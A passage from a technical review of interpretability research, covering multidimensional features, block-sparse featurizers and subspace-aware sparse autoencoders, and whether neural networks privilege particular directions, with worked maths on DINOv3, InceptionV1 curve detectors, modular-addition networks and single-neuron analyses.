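SMixAE and the mixture of factor analysers also use units with several dimensions. The mixture model assumes that each activation comes from a single component, so it does poorly on activations that are sums of several components. When Fel and colleagues added up its components instead, its score rose to 0.88.

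*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, reports that the ordinary SAE could use as many of its best directions as a block contains, so it didn't have the disadvantage of matching a single direction against a whole block. Still, the data were generated from the model that block-sparse featurizers assume. The test therefore shows that training can recover such structure where it exists, but not how common the structure is in real networks.

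### How many dimensions a block uses

For real activations, Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. Larger blocks always improved the reconstruction, so the researchers compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has three dimensions, specifying the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits. Larger blocks therefore save bits on specifying what is active but need more bits for the coordinates. The Grassmannian version reached its shortest description with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the vanilla version with one to three.

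The calculation also includes storage for the dictionary. It counts $b(d-b)$ numbers for a $b$-dimensional block in $d$ dimensions, which is how many are needed to specify a subspace. Specifying an orthonormal frame would take $b(b-1)/2$ more. For $b = 3$, these are the three rotation angles that remain undetermined in ISA after whitening.

A second measurement was stable rank, which indicates how much of its space a block uses. It is the total variance of the block's codes divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Stable rank averaged between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. This result is the basis for the headline finding that visual concepts in DINOv3 typically have two to four dimensions.

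The figure of two to four depends on the measure. Fel and colleagues also computed an effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and gives more weight to weak directions. It was roughly ten for 16-dimensional blocks of the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. The two measures can easily differ this much. If one direction has a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 but the effective rank is 11.5. Most of these blocks probably contain more than one direction, but "two to four" describes only the dominant ones.

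A three-dimensional block may not hold a single three-dimensional concept. Take two independent, one-dimensional features that are each active on 10% of inputs. In separate blocks, they use 0.2 active blocks per input on average. In a shared block they use only 0.19, because the block counts once when both are active. Separating two features therefore never lowers the average number of active blocks if one block has room for both. ISA excludes such shared blocks by requiring irreducibility, but block-sparse featurizers have no comparable rule. Some of the measured dimensions could come from separate features that share a block, and a separability test on each block's codes could check this.

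### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar design to language models. They first explain why ordinary SAEs use so many directions for one feature. Suppose a feature fills a circle of radius $t$ and the SAE may use only one direction per point. With $N$ evenly spaced lines through the centre, the worst point lies halfway between two lines, $t\sin(\pi/2N)$ from the nearest. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 16 lines, and keeping it within 1% takes 158. For a feature that fills a sphere in $q$ dimensions, the number of lines needed grows at least in proportion to $(t/\text{error})^{q-1}$. Two directions would be enough for the circle if both could be active together, but they prove that an SAE's penalty on $\sum_i|f_i|$ makes the two-direction solution unstable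 when further directions are available.

Their alternative has an encoder $E_k$ and a decoder $D_k$ for each block. For an activation $h$, it keeps the $s$ blocks with the largest norms $\lVert E_kh\rVert$ and reconstructs $h$ as the sum of their contributions $D_kE_kh$. The training objective adds the nuclear norm (the sum of singular values) of each product $D_kE_k$, which discourages blocks from using unnecessary dimensions.

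Their recovery theorem concerns a single feature whose values are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius $t$ in a $q$-dimensional subspace. It assumes that blocks have at least $q$ dimensions, that one block is active at a time, and that the weight $\lambda$ of the nuclear norm is positive but small enough. Every global minimum then uses a single block, which recovers the subspace. The first version of the paper added that any two global minima differ only by the index of the block and "an orthogonal rotation" within the subspace. The current version instead states that the product $D_kE_k$ is unique up to the index of the block.

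The newer statement is the accurate one, as a short calculation shows. The variance of the feature is $t^2/q$ in every direction of its subspace. If the product multiplies a direction by $w$, that direction adds $(1-w)^2t^2/q + \lambda w$ to the objective, which is smallest at $w = 1 - \lambda q/(2t^2)$. With $P$ as the projector onto the subspace, the optimal product is

$$D_kE_k = \Bigl(1-\frac{\lambda q}{2t^2}\Bigr)P.$$

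The objective depends on $D_k$ and $E_k$ only through their product. Doubling $D_k$ and halving $E_k$ therefore gives another global minimum, and no rotation connects the two solutions. The current training procedure requires decoder columns of unit length, which rules out this example but still allows two columns to meet at 45° instead of 90°. The matrices are thus determined only up to a general invertible transform, as in ISA before whitening. Penalising $\tfrac12(\lVert D_k\rVert^2 + \lVert E_k\rVert^2)$, the sum of squared entries, would reduce this freedom to rotations. The minimum of this penalty over all factorisations equals the nuclear norm of the product, so the optimal product would stay the same.

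When several blocks compete, the selection step also restricts the choice of $E_k$, because stretching $E_k$ changes the norm that decides whether block $k$ is active, while rotating it does not.

On GPT-2, with equal training data, the method reduced absorption, a common SAE failure in which a general feature, such as "starts with the letter S", fails to activate because a more specific feature has taken over its role. The absorption rate was 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for the best ordinary SAE, and the method's automated interpretability score was almost the same as that of the highest-scoring ordinary SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that identifying a subspace does not give interpretable coordinates within it, and that they still rely on manual inspection there.

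### Principal components as a convention

PCA is a reasonable way to display the inside of a block. For a fixed sample with distinct variances, it returns the same axes, up to sign, whichever frame the training run learned. But ordering the axes by variance is the analyst's choice. Rotating the axes changes the colours in an image but not the distances between contributions, so the closeness of two patches in a block is more trustworthy than a difference between them "along the first component".

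In some cases the rule selects nothing. In the setting of Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem, the variance is $t^2/q$ in every direction, so the one case with a proof of recovery is also a case in which PCA has no axes to offer. A computer will return some anyway, determined by sampling error. When two variances $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ are close but unequal, the axes exist but are hard to estimate. For $N$ independent samples of a Gaussian block, the angle of the estimated axis has a standard deviation of about

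$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/N}}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}\ \text{radians}.$$

| Ratio of the variances | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6° | 0.8° | 0.3° |
| 1.2 | 9.9° | 3.1° | 1.0° |
| 1.02 | Undetermined | 29° | 9° |

Patches from one image, or words from one text, resemble each other, so real errors would be larger than these.

More data from the same source reduces this error, but a different source can have different axes. Fel and colleagues show a DINOv3 block that covers both cabbages and cauliflowers. In a balanced set of photographs, the first component might run from one vegetable to the other. If the sample contained only cabbages, the first component would have to follow some difference among cabbages, even though the network and the block were the same. The axes also depend on whether the mean is subtracted. Fel and colleagues' formula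 does not subtract it, so if all contributions lie on one side of the origin, the first axis will tend to point towards their average. The intensity component that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is similar.

Researchers can also use labels to choose a direction within a block. To test how well blocks detect ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues fitted a direction inside each block to labelled images of each class. Blocks detected classes better than single SAE directions did, and the advantage grew with block size. Part of this advantage may come from the fitting, which has more coefficients to adjust in a larger block.

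### Sparsity instead of independence

The uniqueness theorem of Gutch and Theis assumes independent blocks and an invertible mixing matrix. Huang and Hahn's partition comes close to this setting because it divides the whole space and aims for independence. If the activations did consist of independent, irreducible blocks in perpendicular subspaces, with no Gaussian components, the theorem implies that those subspaces would be the unique finest partition with zero total correlation. The theorem would not guarantee that the distance-based loss has the same minimum or that training reaches it.

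The sparse dictionaries are much further from meeting the proof's assumptions. A DINOv3 dictionary with 32,768 three-dimensional blocks has 98,304 directions in a 768-dimensional space. A mixing matrix with 128 times as many columns as rows has no inverse, so the proof does not apply.

Grouping by sparsity can also give different subspaces from grouping by independence. This can happen with two perpendicular planes in four dimensions, each with an irreducible, non-Gaussian distribution of values.

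| Activity of the planes | With independence (ISA) | With block sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Always active together, with independent values | Both planes are determined | Any split into two planes fits |
| Never active together | All four dimensions form one block | Both planes are determined |

If the planes are always active together, the data fill all four dimensions, and any two perpendicular planes reconstruct every point with two active blocks. Only the independence of the values identifies the true pair. If the planes are never active together, every point lies on one of them, so a method that activates one block at a time can find both. ISA cannot separate the planes in this case, because activity in one rules out activity in the other, which makes them dependent. Engels and colleagues' definition of a mixture covers this second case. Huang and Hahn deliberately place mutually exclusive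 features in the same subspace, so their method and a block-sparse featurizer could divide the same activations differently without either failing.

Results about sparse codes also answer two separate questions. One is whether an activation determines its code when the dictionary is known, and the other is whether the activations determine the dictionary. Fel and colleagues' derivation of the penalty holds the dictionary fixed. The first version of Dalili and Mahdavi's paper cites a condition for recovering the active blocks,

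$$s < \tfrac12\Bigl(1+\frac1\mu\Bigr),$$

where $s$ is the number of active blocks and $\mu$ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks. This also presupposes a known dictionary. The planes that are always active together show why it cannot settle the second question. They are perpendicular, so $\mu = 0$ and the condition holds for any $s$, yet sparsity does not determine them.

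Large dictionaries can violate the condition. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 model has 4,096 blocks of six directions in 768 dimensions and activates 20 blocks at a time. That many directions cannot all be nearly perpendicular. If each block is orthonormal, the average sum of squared cosines between two blocks is at least 0.045. The largest squared cosine is at least a sixth of that, so $\mu$ is at least 0.087, and the condition allows at most six active blocks. The guarantee therefore does not cover this model, but the correct blocks may often be recoverable anyway, because the condition is for the worst case.

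In an idealised case, sparsity provably identifies the dictionary. Suppose there is no noise, all blocks have dimension $b$ and different subspaces, the values of active blocks have a joint density, and every block is sometimes active alone. Nonzero activations then fall into each block's subspace with positive probability. They fall into any other $b$-dimensional subspace with probability zero, because it meets each block's subspace, and each sum of several, only in a set of lower dimension. The exact distribution therefore determines all the subspaces, but not a basis for any of them. This argument doesn't carry over to real activations, because they are noisy and the DINOv3 featurizers kept 8 to 64 blocks active on every patch. The current version of Dalili and Mahdavi's paper also proves recovery only for a single feature and leaves sums of features to future work.

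Fel and colleagues doubt that block sparsity suits every kind of data, and name language and video as cases where they expect a mismatch.

### Comparing training runs

Without a guarantee, a natural check is to train again and compare the results. Two runs can learn the same subspace with different bases, so comparing individual vectors can make a stable result look unstable. For example, if the two bases of a four-dimensional subspace differ by an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all $\pm\tfrac12$, each vector in one basis has a cosine of only 0.5 in absolute value with each vector in the other.

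Principal angles avoid this problem. Let $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns that span the two subspaces. The singular values of $U^{\mathsf T}V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Rotating either basis multiplies $U^{\mathsf T}V$ by an orthogonal matrix on one side, which leaves the singular values unchanged. For two subspaces of dimension $b$ with projectors $P_U$ and $P_V$, the mean squared cosine is

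$$\frac1b\lVert U^{\mathsf T}V\rVert^2 = \frac1b\,\mathrm{tr}(P_UP_V).$$

It equals 1 for identical subspaces, including the rotated four-dimensional block.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure on three ordinary SAEs for Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structure. The SAEs differed only in their random seed. Some directions responded to biologically meaningful sites, such as amino acids that bind zinc, but had no close match in the other runs. The runs may have learned the same subspace but with a different basis in each. To test this, they took up to eight directions from each run that were active on the same amino acids as the unmatched direction, and compared the spans across runs.

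| Comparison | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|
| A subspace and a rotated copy of itself | 1.00 |
| Directions for single amino acids, grouped by matching vectors | 0.85 |
| Directions for single amino acids, grouped by activity | 0.36 |
| Five functional sites, grouped by activity | 0.13 |
| Two random eight-dimensional subspaces | 0.02 |

The rotation control confirms that the measure ignores the basis. The functional sites score well below 0.36, which is the fair comparison because both rows use the same grouping. Jedryszek and Crook conclude that they found no shared subspace with this grouping method, and note that they tested only five directions and did not vary the group size.

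An average can also hide partial agreement. If two eight-dimensional spans share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, their mean squared cosine is about 0.14, close to the score of the functional sites. With three shared directions, it is about 0.38. Listing each principal angle would distinguish a few shared directions from weak overlap everywhere. Methods that learn blocks directly would make this test easier because the groups would not need to be assembled afterwards.

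### Intervening on a whole subspace

The same reasoning applies to experiments that change an activation. To transfer the content of a subspace from an activation $h'$ to another activation $h$, one replaces $h$ by

$$h + P(h'-h),$$

where $P$ is the projector onto the subspace. Since $P$ does not depend on the basis, neither does the result. Replacing only the coordinate along a unit vector $q$ gives $h + qq^{\mathsf T}(h'-h)$, which does. In a plane, one can choose $q$ so that this coordinate contains the entire difference between the two activations, or none of it. A failed intervention on one coordinate may thus only reflect an unlucky choice of axes.

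Huang and Hahn transferred whole subspaces in GPT-2 to test whether a single one carried a particular piece of information, such as the previous word. They measured the concentration of the effects with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for subspaces from clustered SAE directions and 0.21 for random ones. These averages include versions that correct for the size and variance of the subspaces. Without the corrections, clustered SAE directions did better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn reported results for the training settings that scored best on these tests, which probably inflates their method's scores somewhat.

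A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1,536 coordinates per activation. The prompt included a false claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed later by a question about the field of his prize. The model could answer from the prompt or from what it had learned in training, and it followed the prompt in about 60% of more than 500 such cases. Huang and Hahn then transferred one 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model had no stored answer. The model now followed the prompt every time. When they took the same subspace from a prompt in which only the first mention of the name was invented, which disrupts copying from the prompt instead, the model gave its stored answer as often as before. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the copying. This is good evidence that the two subspaces have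 separate roles, though the 256-dimensional one could well contain finer structure.

Moving around within a subspace takes more care, because the activations may occupy only a small part of it. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer on the image generator SDXL and found a block for pretzels. When they set this block to values it had taken on real inputs, SDXL generated pretzels of different shapes. For other blocks, including ones for hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a curved two-dimensional grid to the observed values and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, but Fel and colleagues note that the grid's two axes have no interpretable meaning.

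## Whether the network itself singles out directions

The uniqueness theorems and the learned subspaces describe how activations are distributed. The network's weights and nonlinearities could still act differently on one direction in a block than on its rotated copies. That direction would then play a special role in the computation, even if every basis of the block fitted the activations equally well.

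### A test for privileged directions

Let $u$ be a block's contribution to an activation, and let $F(u)$ be what a later part of the network computes from it while the rest of the activation stays fixed. We can test whether the network singles out directions within the block by replacing $u$ with $Qu$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, and comparing $F(Qu)$ with $F(u)$. The network's weights must stay fixed in this test. If the weights $W$ applied to the block were also changed to $WQ^{\mathsf T}$, the output would stay the same for every $Q$, because $(WQ^{\mathsf T})(Qu) = Wu$. Changing both only describes the same computation in a different basis, like the changes of basis in ISA.

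The two will usually differ, since turning Monday into Thursday ought to change the answer. What matters is whether the change takes the same form wherever $u$ starts. If every rotation $Q$ has a linear map $T_Q$ with

$$F(Qu) = T_Q\,F(u) \quad \text{for all } u,$$

then $F$ treats all directions of the block alike. If some rotation has no such map, $F$ has privileged directions.

A linear reader $F(u) = Wu$ passes this test if $W$ maps no nonzero vector in the block to zero. In that case some matrix $W^+$ undoes $W$ on the block, and $T_Q = WQW^+$ works. A linear layer can single out a direction by mapping it to zero. It can also stretch one direction more than another, but the test does not detect this because a later linear layer could reverse it.

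With an elementwise nonlinearity, however, $T_Q$ may not exist. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, separately for each neuron. If two neurons take the two coordinates of a plane as input, then $F(u) = (\max(u_1,0), \max(u_2,0))$. This $F$ maps $(-1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$. A half turn $Q$ moves $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, which $F$ maps to $(1,1)$. $T_Q$ would therefore have to send $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which is impossible because a linear map always sends zero to zero.

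Inside the layer of neurons, the axes are strongly privileged. Suppose applying an orthogonal matrix $R$ before ReLU gives the same result as applying it after. Inputs with a single active neuron then show that no column of $R$ has a negative entry. Two perpendicular columns without negative entries cannot both be nonzero in the same row, so $R$ only permutes the neurons.

The residual stream, which carries activations from layer to layer in a language model, has no such axes by design. Each layer reads it and writes to it through weight matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices and get exactly the same model. (Normalisation layers often rescale single coordinates, but one can merge that scaling into the next matrix first.)

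The weights link each neuron's axis to a direction in the stream. A ReLU neuron computes $\max(w_i^{\mathsf T}h + b_i, 0)$ from the activation $h$, and the part of $w_i$ that lies in a block is the direction the neuron reads there. These directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the block has dimensions.

Each neuron has a preferred direction, but the effects of many neurons can average out. Suppose an even number $n$ of ReLU neurons without biases read a plane at evenly spaced angles, and add up their responses to a unit vector in that plane. Over all directions of the vector, the highest sum is $1/\cos(180°/n)$ times the lowest. It is 41% higher for four neurons, 8% for eight and 2% for sixteen. The result of the test therefore depends on whether $F$ is one neuron's activation or the output of the whole group.

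### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves, each at its own range of orientations. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described these neurons in 2020, and later work with SAEs found more directions that filled most of the gaps between their orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer on the same model and found one 16-dimensional block that was active for curves at every orientation.

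To see how the block encodes orientation, they showed the network synthetic curves turned through a full circle and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$. Since $\theta = 0°$ and $\theta = 360°$ are the same curve, $m(\theta)$ is a closed loop, which one can split into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega\geq1}\bigl(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\bigr),$$

up to a constant. The vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ span a plane in which the loop winds $\omega$ times.

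| Mode | Share of variance | A turn that leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| $\omega = 1$ | 59% | 360° |
| $\omega = 2$ | 18% | 180° |
| $\omega = 3$ | 12% | 120° |
| All higher modes | 11% | |

A Fourier series can fit any loop, so Fel and colleagues tested whether the higher modes were noise. They fed the trained block an input containing only the first mode, plus noise that matched the remaining variance. Each higher mode then received about 0.06% of the variance. The second and third modes had originally received 18% and 12%, so they come from the network.

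They also help to explain why curve detectors can be selective. A neuron that reads only the first plane has a cosine response, which is positive over half the circle. One that reads the three modes with equal strength and a common peak responds as

$$\cos\theta + \cos2\theta + \cos3\theta = \cos2\theta\,(1+2\cos\theta),$$

which is positive within 45° of the preferred orientation and elsewhere only in two tiny bumps, at about 2% of the peak. A small negative bias would remove the bumps. Fel and colleagues attribute another known observation to the second mode, namely that some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°.

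In the first plane, neurons with different preferred orientations read different directions. More than two such directions form an overcomplete set, so a point's coefficients on them are not unique. For example, the unit vectors at 0°, 60° and 120° satisfy $w_{60} = w_0 + w_{120}$, so the point $w_{60}$ can be written with a coefficient of either 1 or 0 on $w_{60}$. Any two of the three vectors form a basis, which would give every point unique coordinates, but the neurons provide no reason to prefer one pair.

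Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of SAE directions an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. This seems right for the SAE, whose directions depend on its dictionary size, but it doesn't carry over to the neurons, which are part of the network. They also say that no coordinate of a block's code is privileged, but this concerns the learned frame, which is arbitrary whatever the neurons do. The curve measurements show tuning and variance, but a direct test would be to rotate the block's contribution, leave the next layer unchanged and see which neurons respond differently.

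### Neuron phases in modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition allow a more complete answer, because researchers can work out what every neuron reads and writes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to compute $x + y$ modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency $k$, which places the number $x$ at angle $\omega x$ on a circle, with $\omega = 2\pi k/23$. From two inputs, the neuron reads

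$$\cos(\omega x+\varphi) + \cos(\omega y+\varphi),$$

so its phase $\varphi$ is the direction it reads in the plane of that circle. Its effect on the score of a candidate answer $j$ is proportional to $\cos(\omega j + 2\varphi)$, with exactly twice the input phase.

If one replaces ReLU by squaring, which simplifies the algebra, the neuron's contribution to the score of $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\,\bigl[\cos\omega(x+y-j) + 2\cos(\omega j+2\varphi) + \cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\varphi)\bigr].$$

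The first term in the brackets is largest at the correct answer and does not contain the phase. The other two depend on the phase and would push the network toward wrong answers. They cancel in the sum over a group of neurons if the points at angles $2\varphi$ and $4\varphi$ on the unit circle each average to zero across the group.

Three neurons with phases 120° apart are enough for this. The table gives the value of the brackets for the correct answer when $x = y = j = 0$, first for phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, then for phases of 30°, 150° and 270°.

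| Neuron | First set of phases | Second set of phases |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The individual contributions change completely, but their sum stays the same for every input and answer. The directions that the three neurons read therefore cannot be recovered from the network's outputs. If we instead rotate both inputs on the circle by an angle $\delta$ and keep the weights fixed, the summed output rotates by $2\delta$, whatever the inputs were. Because a map $T_Q$ exists for every rotation, the group of neurons has no privileged direction, although each neuron in it does.

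Trained networks come close to this ideal. He et al. found that phases were spread almost uniformly within each frequency, and the averages of $\cos$ and $\sin$ of $\varphi$, $2\varphi$, $3\varphi$ and $4\varphi$ were all near zero. With 11 frequencies, each plane had about 47 neurons on average. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a more general form of the task, with phases that are uniform and independent across neurons.

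He and colleagues also replaced ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, squares and fourth powers, but fell to 4.1%, about chance, with the identity function. The network therefore needs a nonlinearity here, but not the sharp corner of ReLU, which in principle marks particular directions.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, measured how far a real group of ReLU neurons is from treating all directions alike. They studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 59, and interpreted the neurons as sample points for an integral over all phases:

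$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos k(a+b-c).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer, and $k$ includes the factor $2\pi/59$. An exact integral would have no privileged direction. The sum over the neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency.

The evidence for uniform phases looks weaker in other runs, but some of the checks are hard to pass even when phases are uniformly random. Yip and colleagues required the average gap between neighbouring phases to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 of 100 otherwise well-behaved models met this condition. Phases drawn independently from a uniform distribution have gaps whose mean and standard deviation are nearly equal, so a single frequency would pass only slightly more than half the time.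 In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), phases also looked evenly spread only about half the time. One group in that work had 14 neurons. The largest gap between 14 random phases is about 84° on average, compared with 26° for even spacing, so random phases would look uneven. The misleading terms may also cancel less well in such a small group.

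The directions that neurons respond to can determine the dimension of the space passed to later layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) models each neuron with a separate phase for each of its two inputs. If the two phases are always equal, the neurons respond only to the vector sum of the two positions, which lies in a flat disc. If the phases vary separately, the neurons preserve both angles, and the representation is a torus.

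The weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B behaves less symmetrically. Gupta and colleagues moved an activation around it, which is close to the rotation test. The output changed faster between the days than near them, so later layers treat the directions of the days differently from the directions between them. But the seven day directions lie in a plane, so they form an overcomplete set, like the curve neurons.

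### Two representations with a fixed relative angle

Weights can also fix an angle between two representations without selecting an axis in either. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how a language model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to compare the number of characters so far in the line with the line's width. It represents both quantities on curved shapes in activation space, and attention weights rotate one shape relative to the other.

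An idealised version uses two circles, with the count at angle $\alpha$ and the width at angle $\beta$. An attention head scores a pair of activations by multiplying them with a weight matrix in between. If this matrix is a rotation by $\delta$, the score is $\cos(\alpha-\beta-\delta)$. With a small negative $\delta$, the score is highest when the count is slightly below the width, meaning the line is nearly full. Rotating both circles by the same angle leaves every score unchanged, but rotating only the count circle shifts the peak by that angle at every width. The network therefore determines the relative angle, while an axis through "40 characters" would be the analyst's choice.

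A separate experiment suggests that the shape of such a representation matters less than how it fits the layers that use it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares small weight updates that improve line breaking. An update trained to place the character counts on an ideal helix raised the helix's fit from $R^2 = 0.69$ to 0.93 for counts between 20 and 150. An update trained on line breaking raised the fit only to 0.73, but its line breaks were off by 4.6 characters on average, compared with 7.3 for the helix update. The helix may have been a poor target, since counts outside the 20–150 range fitted it badly in every version.

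### The case for single neurons

Recent work argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. The best-known example is Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles appeared to have one main role, about 7% appeared to have two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one role.

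This is compatible with multidimensional features. Cammarata, who also co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*, counts the jobs of each neuron. To identify a direction inside a subspace, one needs to know how many neurons share a feature and at which angles they read it. Twelve curve detectors spaced 30° apart would each have one job, but together they would read twelve directions in a plane.

An observation by Cammarata suggests that such directions depend on the size of the network. In versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If neurons divide a continuous feature in the same way, a larger network would have neurons at more angles in the same plane, and the feature itself would not determine those angles.

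*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

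A neuron's output has a definite direction because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. Within a plane, it can move the activation only along one line, so reaching every position takes at least two neurons with different lines. Shone and Dunlap describe neurons as writing in an approximately fixed "basis" across layers, but these vectors are not a basis in the linear-algebra sense, since each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and writes to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates. The 1% figure also has little bearing on angles inside a feature, because a vector pointing between Friday and Saturday would combine two related concepts, and a count of unrelated ones would miss it.

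Each neuron in these language models takes two linear readings of the activation, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the other. It therefore has no single reading direction, and can read two different directions of the same block.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether single neurons are useful units, and names directions and manifolds (curved shapes) as possible alternatives. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, compared with random text. These results are good evidence that strong activations account for most of the model's performance and are easy to describe. They are weaker evidence about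 positions inside a continuous feature, which can depend on the balance between several moderately active neurons. Damage to a few such features could leave the average loss over all text nearly unchanged.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although their share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Shortly before Cammarata's essay appeared, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, described each neuron as contributing to several features in a context-dependent way.

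Each kind of unit may suit a different part of a network. In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said he expected researchers to use something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream, and that the layers of neurons were already fairly sparse and tractable. This matches the rotation argument, since the nonlinearity gives the neurons fixed axes, while the residual stream has none by design. Researchers could connect blocks to neurons by choosing a known block, finding the neurons that take input from it and plotting their angles, as has been done for modular addition.

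### Directions chosen by a label

A researcher can also define a direction from outside the network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. If the days in the idealised weekday heptagon are labelled as weekend or working days, the difference between the two group averages points midway between Saturday and Sunday. With a Friday–Saturday weekend, as in Israel, the direction is 51.4° away. The table lists the days' coordinates along both directions, on a circle of radius 1.

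| Day | Saturday–Sunday weekend | Friday–Saturday weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.22 | −0.62 |
| Tuesday | −0.62 | −1.00 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 | −0.62 |
| Thursday | −0.62 | 0.22 |
| Friday | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Saturday | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Both probes classify every day correctly, with the same margin. The two cases use the same network and activations but different labels. The directions also aren't perpendicular, so they don't form an orthogonal basis of the plane.

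A weekend label doesn't determine a unique direction. Given a suitable threshold, any direction within 25.7° of the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday separates the weekend from the other days perfectly. The training rule selects one direction from this range of about 51°. The label doesn't determine a second axis either. One could use the direction perpendicular to the first, but which direction that is depends on the inner product.

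The probe's direction still has a clear meaning, because moving along it changes how strongly the activation indicates a weekend. This doesn't establish whether the network uses that direction. To test this, one could move the activation the same distance along the probe's direction and along others in the plane, and compare the effects on text about weekends. A large effect along the probe's direction would show that the network responds to it, but many neighbouring directions could have similar effects.

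Directions fitted to labels and directions of single neurons can also differ in usefulness. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or for similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, so the best direction for a label often seems to combine several neurons. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, so a direction's success at steering does not show that it is the only one that works.
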